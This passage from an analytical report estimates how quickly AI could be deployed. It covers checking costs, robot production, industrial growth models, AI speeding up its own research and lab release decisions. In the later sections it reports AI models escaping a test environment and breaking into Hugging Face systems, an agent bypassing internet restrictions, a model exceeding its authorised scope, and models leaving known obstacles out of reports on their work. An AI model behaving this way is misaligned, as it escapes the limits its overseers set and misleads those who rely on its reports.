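Here a is the cost of the AI's attempt, v is the cost of checking it, q is the chance that it is good enough, and w is the cost of having a person do the task.

Suppose a report costs $500 when a person writes it and $5 when an AI does, and 80% of the AI's reports are good enough. If checking each report costs $100, the average cost falls to $205, including the cost of having a person redo the other 20%. If checking costs $450, because the checker has to repeat most of the research, the average is $555 and the firm is better off without AI. Even an AI that never made a mistake would save only $45 a report if the firm still had to spend $450 checking each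 one.

Firms can skip the check when mistakes are cheap. If 2% of reports contain an error that costs $2,000, unchecked errors cost an average of $40 a report, less than a $100 check. If each error costs $1 million, the average rises to $20,000 a report, and the firm will keep checking. Human review is therefore likely to last longest in medicine, engineering and law.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) includes checking AI's work among several costs that keep firms from using AI for every task it can do. In its model, AI can do 60% of tasks and firms hand over at most 80% of those, so AI replaces people in about 48% of tasks. The 60% and 80% figures are assumptions, so the result illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

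AI can also create work for people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that AI adds new tasks of directing and verifying it, and predicts gains comparable to those from electricity or computers, but not explosive ones. Ramani and Wang cite an example in which a resident uses GPT-4 to write a 1,000-word objection to a building project in five minutes, and someone then has to answer it.

AI might be able to do the checking too, and the software company that He and colleagues studied provides some evidence for this. Automated review expanded while human review declined, and developers did not later reverse a larger share of the changes. But people still reviewed most changes.

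Automated checking worked less well for the Center for AI Safety, whose automated judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. Programmers can find many faults by running code, but there is no such test for a design or a business plan. AI will probably cut checking costs most for tasks whose results a computer can test, and those are also the tasks firms can hand over first.

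A second AI that checks the first one's work also helps less if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of the first AI's results are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the errors leaves 0.5% of the results wrong. If the checker is a similar model and catches only half of the errors, 2.5% of the results are still wrong, and a careful customer may want a person to check the results too.

How much human checking a transformation allows depends on the kind of transformation. If reviewing AI's work takes a fifth of the time people used to spend doing that work, AI can still do half of all computer work. But the same workforce could then review at most five times as much work as it used to do, while a decade of 30% growth requires output to rise 14-fold. To allow that rise, review would have to take no more than about 7% of the original time.

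## Adding robots and physical production

Many of the tasks left to people are physical, and AI cannot take them over until someone builds machines for it to control. The argument that hardware will soon catch up is therefore much weaker for manual work than for office work. When a model learns accounting, its developer can rent chips that were already running chatbots. There is no comparable stock of robots, so manufacturers have to build almost all of them after the demand appears, in factories that mostly don't exist yet.

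### The share of work that is physical

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every American occupation by whether people could do it entirely from home. They found that 37% of jobs qualify and that these jobs account for 46% of all wages. The rest require someone to be on site for at least part of the work. The share of jobs that people can do from home is smaller in poorer countries.

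Whether a job must be done in person is a broad test, because it includes teachers and surgeons, whose work is partly mental. Korinek and colleagues instead divide American workers by occupation and put 62.4% in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The remaining 38%, such as builders, drivers, cooks and mechanics, do mainly manual work. Robots therefore matter for between two fifths and three fifths of American jobs.

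### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids (roughly human in shape) | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
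| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing quickly in 2026, though a little more slowly than before. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects them to pass 50,000 for the year. That would be about three times the 2025 figure, or a doubling roughly every seven months. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that makers had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September. The counts depend on what qualifies as a humanoid. Unitree, the second-largest maker, complains that the totals for its rival Agibot include robots on wheels.

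Few of these robots do ordinary manual work. According to Counterpoint figures in El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 34% went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, 19% into guiding visitors in public places, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" may well include theme parks and reception desks.

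Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because buyers who want a robot for a laboratory or a show will not buy millions of them, and output doubles easily when it starts from a few hundred. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, which would mean shipments doubling only every 16 months.

### Reaching 100 million robots a year

An output of 100 million humanoids a year would be 6,250 times the 2025 figure. Getting there takes about 12.6 doublings:

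log₂(100,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 12.6

If output doubles every six months, this takes 6.3 years, until about 2031. If output doubles only once a year, it takes 12.6 years, until about 2038.

When annual output reaches 100 million, there will be about 133 million robots, counting those built in earlier years, if output has quadrupled every year, or about 200 million if it has doubled. A robot working around the clock at human speed would do the work of 4.2 full-time people, so these robots could do the work of 560 to 840 million. Charging, repairs and clumsiness would lower that number, perhaps by a lot.

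A doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, which is about as fast as any wartime industry has grown. Denain and Rivière calculate that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War and output of tanks 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber grew 4.7-fold, starting from almost nothing. Growth has been slower in more recent cases, such as American and European production of artillery shells, which grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States fought in the Second World War for less than four years, and humanoid makers would have to keep up the pace of its tank factories for much longer.

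### Parts, factories and demand

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A simple humanoid needs six of one kind, planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for only 500,000 robots a year, even if all of them went into humanoids. If humanoid output doubled every six months from 2025, it would reach that limit in two and a half years. Making 100 million robots a year would require 200 times the present supply. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each.

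But reducers are much easier to make than chips. They don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least quadruple by 2030 and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant there is quicker. Producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is a modest number for an industry whose product might replace much of the world's manual labour, so the delay comes more from the time it takes to build the first factories than from the number needed.

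Demand for robots could surge if they became good enough. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Where people earn $3 an hour, it would take about 14 months, which is still quick for a machine. But these figures apply only if the robot is as productive per hour as the person, and no robot on sale comes close to that across most manual jobs.

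Suppose such a robot appeared at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 and might plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. If output doubled every year from that plausible range, it would reach 100 million a year between early 2034 and spring 2035. The deployment gap for manual work would then be six to seven years, even if every employer wanted robots at once. The gap would be shorter if the capability came later, because makers would start from a larger base.

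### An economy that builds its own workers

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Binder, who works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts from the possibility of such robots. Today a country gains little by building factories it has no workers to staff. If factories could also build robot workers, the country could put most of its output into more factories, and growth would compound.

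*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, sets out the calculation. It uses official tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, along with the equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out. Every industry's output has to cover four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx + c

Here x lists each industry's yearly output, A is the materials and services industries use up per dollar of output, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, K is the equipment they need per dollar of yearly output, g is the growth rate, and c is household consumption. With c set to zero, the calculation finds the mix of industries that can keep growing together at the highest g.

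Suppose $100 of machines in a single industry produces $100 of output a year, of which $40 replaces materials and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The other $50 becomes new machines, so g is 0.5 a year. If each new machine starts producing at once, the stock of machines doubles in 1.4 years.

Construction time slows this down, because machines that start work today came out of an earlier, smaller output. With a delay of L years,

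g = 0.5 × e^(−gL)

If L is one year, g falls to 0.35 and doubling takes two years. A longer delay holds the economy back more when growth is fast, because the economy would have grown more in the meantime. The relevant delay is about half the building time, because builders use the materials gradually. The series assumes an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

These are the doubling times for the full calculation as it takes in each further cost:

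| Costs included | Years to double at today's operating hours | Years to double if factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Harder mining and dearer energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and installation time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row corresponds to growth of 26% a year at today's hours and 38% if factories run day and night. Consumption, which is a choice, makes the largest difference. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output because those that don't will fall behind.

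Robots hardly slow the economy in this calculation. If factories run day and night, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the economy's doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. But the estimate of how much computing replaces a person is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is far from the worst case.

### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery would be 17% of output in that mix, compared with 1.1% of American output now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the shift to that mix would take, using 71 broader industries and keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level.

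Machinery and metals double within months, while electricity and other utilities take longest. With half of output reinvested, a half-year construction delay and factories running day and night, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If 30% is reinvested and the delay is a year, their first doubling takes 6.7 years. With no construction delay, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

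If energy output is used as a measure of the economy's size, as the series suggests, the economy grows about 17% a year during the first doubling and about 35% during the second. Growth would then pass 30% a year about four years after machines became able to do every job. Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Four years is small compared with that 20-year range, but it would matter more if the range were much narrower.

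### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes complete automation from the start and a planner who invests in the best possible order. Real investors would first need convincing, then compete for the same machine tools, apply for permits and build some of the wrong things, all of which would slow growth. However, the model also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Factories designed without human workers would need less space and equipment, and Binder thinks better methods would make growth considerably faster.

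Some work may also stay with people. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The bottleneck formula for a strict chain gives the same result, but only if everyone moves to the remaining tasks and does them equally well.

Energy could be a harder limit to overcome. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. An economy that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.9, not counting construction time or consumption. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. If so, doubling would take even longer.

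The calculation also measures physical output, which Binder does not convert into gross domestic product (GDP). If machines became very cheap while care and live entertainment became expensive, measured GDP growth could be much lower than the growth in steel and electricity. A doubling of physical output each year therefore does not necessarily mean economic growth above 30%.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact rates than on the central point, that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically. The economists Trammell and Korinek find the same across a range of growth models. The premise most open to doubt is that machines can do all the work of production.

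### Transformation without robots

Only the growth definition of transformation might need robots, because automating office work alone probably wouldn't bring growth to 30% a year. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which leaves out robotics, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. That nearly meets the other definition of transformation, but growth reaches only 15% a year. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for remote work is a tenfold rise in output, which is still only 26% a year if it takes a decade.

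AI could also get more from machines that already exist. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than people, but engineers had to program every movement because the arms could not see or adapt. Better software could let installed arms do new jobs. For these machines, the argument from existing hardware is nearly as strong as it is for office work.

AI could also direct human workers. Someone fitting a heat pump could wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI identified the parts, explained the next step and caught mistakes. A former office worker might then do useful manual work after weeks of training instead of years, although practice, strength and licences would still matter. Factories could put many of these new workers on night shifts, using machines that now stand idle. Binder thinks the early boom might well draw more people into factories.

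The number of people available limits how much AI-directed labor can raise physical output. If everyone in the 37% of jobs that people can do from home moved into the other 63%, those jobs would have 59% more workers. If AI guidance also raised each worker's output by half, which is a guess, physical output would rise to about 2.4 times its current level, enough for a little over three years of 30% annual growth. Robot makers would need longer than that to reach 100 million robots a year, but AI could start directing people as soon as it was good enough, while the robot factories were still being built.

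## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest case for treating the deployment gap as secondary rests on the fact that an AI laboratory can use a new model as soon as it has trained one, without waiting for factories as robot makers do or for permits as hospitals do. If AI makes AI research much faster, models could soon become good enough to remove the other delays, and most firms' slow adoption of earlier versions would hardly matter.

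The argument has four steps. First, a laboratory uses its models in its own research. Second, this speeds up the research. Third, the resulting better models speed it up again. Fourth, those models shorten the delays everywhere else by designing chips, finding ways to run AI on fewer chips, and writing the software that connects AI to a firm's records. There is good evidence that laboratories use their own models and some evidence that this speeds up their research. The evidence for the last two steps is much weaker.

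### Laboratories as their own first customers

An AI laboratory avoids most of what slows AI adoption at other firms. It doesn't have to buy the model, and its managers already believe AI is useful. Even so, Amodei told Patel that adoption inside Anthropic was fast but "not infinitely fast".

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the new share could be large or still quite small. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* said that many employees used Sol, the cheaper of the two models, as their default for technical and other work.

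In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge was too generous, which is a reason to be careful with such ratings.

### How much faster the research goes

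Even if Claude really leads a quarter of the work, research may not go much faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process improves:

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and k is the speed-up of that part. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is consistent with this figure.

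In February, Amodei estimated an overall speed-up of 15 to 20%. Anthropic staff surveyed for the April system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. The two figures may also measure different things. If coding took a fifth of research time and AI made it four times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 18%, even though programmers had good reason to report a fourfold gain.

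Counts of lines of code are even less informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Patel objected in the interview that compilers, which turn code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in some sense, and nobody calls that automating programming. Amodei agreed that the share of lines was a "very weak criterion". He distinguished writing lines of code from doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, which include setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and from doing all of them.

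People also have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Reviewers' workload doubled at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

AI may be starting to help with research decisions as well as coding. When Anthropic compared its Claude models' decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is again a company's test of its own product, but choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that would otherwise stay with people and limit the speed-up.

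### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A one-off speed-up of 20%, or even 100%, would bring the capability date forward without making the deployment gap unimportant. The stronger claim is that each improvement will cause a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the laboratory gets no more researchers or chips. In their model it happens when

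r × u × c > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research productivity from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's capabilities index. The return to research, r, is the eventual percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research. Higher algorithmic efficiency means that training a model of a given quality takes less computing. The last term, c, converts efficiency into points on the index.

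They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They put c at about 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual rise, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff said, the gain is about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points to meet the condition.

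At 9% a point, each point of improvement eventually produces another 0.56 points, those produce 0.32 more, and so on. The gains keep shrinking, and the total levels off at about 2.3 points, more than double the first improvement.

The result is sensitive to both the productivity gain and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting these into the formula gives:

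| Productivity gain over 16 points | Further points from each point gained, if efficiency triples every year | Further points from each point gained, if efficiency grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the last figure is above 1, and it depends on both a self-reported gain that is probably too high and the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress. All the figures would be lower if research inputs now grow more than threefold a year, which is likely after the surge in internal coding. The paper's conclusion that the feedback is not yet strong enough therefore looks right, but the margin is small and better models could change that. Its authors think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

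The newest models may have raised it further. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as "High" for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* explains that a model at this level can support and speed up AI research, for instance by suggesting changes to code or training, but still needs human supervision. The rating doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

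Supervising the model may also take more work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who has to look for problems the AI did not mention saves less time by using it.

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage to almost nothing, overall efficiency would at most double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's rated speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

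Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This could happen without growth in effective compute tripling, because new ideas may become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself for now on a middle path between a stall and full self-improvement, where AI makes small teams far more productive and people still choose the direction.

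### Dividing research among millions of copies

Once AI can do all the work of a researcher, a laboratory could run an enormous number of copies of it. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress may then depend on how well anyone can divide the research, coordinate it and combine the results. Models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, usually leave this out.

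Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and 10 of those weeks consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Ninety researchers could share the other 90 weeks of work and finish in 11 weeks, but even a million researchers could not finish in less than 10.

Faster thinking could speed up work that extra copies can't. At 50 times human speed, as AI 2027 forecasts, AI researchers could do 10 weeks of thinking in about a day and a half. But if the steps are experiments, each one takes as long as the chips need to run it. AI might also find better ways to divide research, so this argument supports a delay more than a permanent limit.

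Epoch estimated that experiments and other preliminary work used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of its models used only 10%. It is unclear to what extent better researchers could make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

Research also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. AI 2027's compute forecast predicts that in 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its computing for experiments, 20% for generating training data, 5–10% for running AI researchers and about 20% for serving customers. By comparison, OpenAI used 44% of its computing to run finished models in 2025.

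Customers could still get more computing, because the forecast also has the company's total growing 3.4-fold a year. If their share fell from 44% to 20% in one year, they would have about 1.5 times as much as before, compared with 3.4 times if their share had held steady. A laboratory that shifts computing to research in the hope of speeding it up therefore prolongs the hardware shortage for everyone else, at least until the research succeeds.

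### From better models to faster deployment

The research could help by improving chips, but probably not quickly. AI 2027, which otherwise expects extremely fast progress, predicted in April 2025 that AI-designed chips would raise the performance of the average new chip in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, after adjusting for chip size. That 9% gain equals about five weeks of growth when the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold a year. Chipmakers would also need the plants to make the new designs.

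Software that needs less computing could help sooner, because it runs on chips firms already have. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scores 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. If most of that saving reflects less computing, it increased the supply of AI workers more than a year of new chips would at 2.5-fold annual growth. But lower token prices explain some of it, and the test doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the research behind the saving.

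AI can also do part of the work a firm must do to adopt it. Amodei gave Patel the example of an old program for checking code before release, which a firm has to rewrite before it can use AI properly. The model can rewrite the program, but people have to tell it to and change the security permissions.

Suppose a firm needs twelve months to rewrite its software and then six months to get approvals. AI that rewrites software ten times as fast would cut the total from 18 months to about seven. Doubling that speed would save less than three more weeks. Better models would therefore shorten the gap a lot in firms where technical work causes most of the delay, but very little where lawyers, regulators or insurers do.

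Faster AI research may also fail to produce the improvements most firms need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could improve very quickly because a computer can check the results, as it can in programming and mathematics. AI might then get much better at training AI while remaining unreliable at running an office. Broad capabilities could still follow, for example if a narrow system found a way to make models learn on the job, an ability Patel thinks they lack.

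If broad capabilities accelerate, transformation should come sooner, but the deployment gap could grow. Suppose that without this acceleration, AI would become able to do half of computer work in 2034 and actually do it in 2040. If faster research moves the first date to 2030 and the second to 2038, transformation comes two years earlier, but the gap grows from six years to eight. It grows because research has sped up more than the approvals and reorganisation that firms still have to go through.

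Slow deployment can also slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress still depends on more computing, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow revenue and therefore further growth. Local opposition can slow research more directly by blocking data centres. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What laboratories have and what they release

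The deployment gap can begin while a capable system is still in the laboratory, and some models are never released. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and that a research model OpenAI never meant to release played a main part.

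A laboratory can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing working attacks on software flaws, though OpenAI planned to give vetted specialists fuller access gradually. For those tasks, there was still a gap after the release between what the model could do and what most customers could use it for.

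OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The company kept releasing smaller models. Its list of releases includes GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, which it describes as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the token price, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

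The next Astra model to reach customers was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI added it to its work and coding products and its developer service that day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). If it is at least as good as the version OpenAI shelved, customers got that level of ability 17 to 47 days later than planned.

OpenAI released a GPT-6.2 model for ordinary chats to ChatGPT's paying subscribers in late November. Free users have to wait longer, and Geekweek reports that OpenAI gave no date for them. In October, by contrast, the company had made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users.

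Delays of a few weeks are trivial next to an adoption time of 2 to 15 years, but they would matter more if AI research sped up. If progress became five times as fast, a two-month delay would leave the public as far behind the laboratory as a ten-month delay does now. A laboratory might also wait much longer to release its best model, because the model kept failing safety tests or because the chips were worth more in research than in serving customers.

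Withholding a drop-in AI worker for two years would add almost two years to the gap between capability and deployment, since firms could do little to prepare for a model they couldn't try. Firms that have to reorganise to use AI would lose less time, because they could start reorganising with the weaker models already on sale.

A laboratory that holds back a model's release can still use the model in research. In September 2026, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that let them operate tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Such a pause slows the research itself, so it can delay new capabilities as well as their release.

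## Combining the parts in one model

Chip supply, AI capability and adoption each limit how much work AI does, but only the tightest limit counts at any one time. Which limit is tightest depends on how fast each of the three grows, so a forecaster has to put them all into the same calculation, which at its simplest is basic arithmetic.

### A model to run by hand

The number of AI workers in use is the smaller of the number the chips can run and the number employers want:

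W = min(H, a × d × J)

Here W is the number of AI workers in use, H is the number the chips can run, a is the share of tasks AI can do, d is the share of firms that have adopted AI, and J is the number of knowledge jobs, about one billion. The other starting values are illustrative:

- The chips can run 100 million AI workers, and this number grows 2.6 times a year, like the raw computing power of the world's AI chips.
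- AI can do 16% of tasks, which is close to Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index. The share doubles every year until it reaches 100%, which is a guess.
- 22% of firms use AI, and the share rises along the logistic curve fitted to the Census Bureau's survey.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | Firms using AI | AI workers employers want | AI workers the chips can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 22% | 35 million | 100 million |
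| 1 | 32% | 29% | 93 million | 260 million |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 240 million | 676 million |
| 3 | 100% | 47% | 466 million | 1,760 million |

The chips can always run more AI workers than employers want, so hardware never limits deployment. Half of firms use AI after 3.4 years. AI can do every task by then, so it does half of all knowledge work at that point. It becomes able to do half of that work after just over 1.6 years, so the deployment gap is about 1.7 years.

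Now suppose that every firm adopts AI at once:

| Year | AI workers employers want | AI workers the chips can run | AI workers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1 | 320 million | 260 million | 260 million |
| 2 | 640 million | 676 million | 640 million |
| 3 | 1,000 million | 1,760 million | 1,000 million |

Hardware limits AI deployment for the first 1.8 years, but the shortage is small. AI does half of all knowledge work only two weeks later than it would with unlimited chips. With these inputs, hardware is mainly a constraint if adoption is fast, and even then it is a brief one.

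### What would change the result

Changing one input at a time gives these dates for AI doing half of all knowledge work:

| Change | Years, if adoption follows the curve | Years, if adoption is instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Chips can run only 24 million AI workers in year 0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Chips can run only 10 million in year 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Chip supply grows 1.5 times a year | 4.0 | 4.0 |
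| Ability grows 1.5 times a year | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| AI can already do every task | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Ability stops at 60% of tasks | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Adopting firms give AI three quarters of the tasks it can do | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Adoption is half as fast | 6.7 | – |
| Adoption is twice as fast | 2.3 | – |

The date depends most on adoption speed and on a limit on AI's ability, while faster progress in ability doesn't change it. If AI could already do every task, firms would still need 3.4 years to reach the halfway point, and all of that time would count as deployment gap.

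The model probably makes the gap too short because it assumes that a firm using AI gives it every task it can do. If adopting firms never gave AI more than half of those tasks, AI's share of all knowledge work would approach half but never reach it. The starting point is realistic, though, because 35 million AI workers would do 3.5% of the work, which is close to the roughly 4% of computer work that the Census Bureau's figures for time saved imply.

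The result for hardware is less certain than the first two tables suggest. The figures for ability and adoption come from the summer of 2026, but the estimate behind the 100 million includes chips that manufacturers will ship through 2027. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the chips available eighteen months earlier, in mid-2026, may have been able to run only about 24 million AI workers. In that case, hardware limits AI work for about the first three years, which better fits the signs of a shortage in 2026. During that time, AI does up to a third less work than employers want, but it still reaches half of the work on the same date, because the supply of chips catches up just before adoption reaches that level. With instant adoption, the shortage lasts almost four years and delays the halfway point by a year and a half.

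Hardware causes a severe delay only if computing capacity both starts low and grows slowly. If chips could initially run 24 million AI workers and memory limited growth to a factor of 1.7 a year, AI would do half of knowledge work after 5.7 years, more than two years later than adoption alone would allow.

The inputs also affect each other, which a hand calculation leaves out. If firms adopt AI faster as it improves, the date moves towards the right-hand column, where hardware matters more. A hardware shortage would then raise prices and slow adoption again.

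### GATE

Larger models let these quantities depend on one another. One of the most detailed is Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, whose equations appear in *GATE* (2025). In this model, spending on AI makes AI more capable, capable AI takes over tasks and raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI.

The AI development module turns spending into effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips. Research raises the efficiency of both hardware and software:

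yearly growth in efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × I^λ

E is the efficiency reached so far, I is research spending, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by 10%. The exponent φ sets how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. For software it is 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 20%. Better software helps every chip already in use, but hardware improvements require buying new chips. About 30% of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

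Buying chips quickly costs extra, because suppliers have to expand. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a share of those already in use, buyers pay the normal price multiplied by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs ten times. The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years, taken from a study of 635 chip plants, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. The exponent of 4 is a judgement, and it looks too high because computing power has recently more than doubled each year while buyers got more performance for each dollar.

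The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. With the default settings, that share is roughly

f = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

where C is the effective compute behind the best model, in operations. The share stays at 10% until C reaches 10^30.5, is 55% at 10^33.5, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Letting a model work for longer can replace some of the training. Using 100 times as much computing per task makes up for a training run ten times smaller, up to a limit of about 316 times smaller.

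The number of AI workers on each task equals the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power one worker needs. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power per worker as the easiest. Before any gains in software, one AI worker on the hardest task needs 10^24 operations a year, which is what 32 H100s can do at their rated speed.

The economic module combines the work of people and AI using the bottleneck formula, with an elasticity of about 0.61, and then adds buildings and machines. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary investment, chips and research so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

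None of these equations represents slow adoption. Once AI can do a task, the planner gives it that task as soon as there are enough chips. Adoption in GATE is therefore instant, and hardware is the main source of delay.

### What GATE predicts

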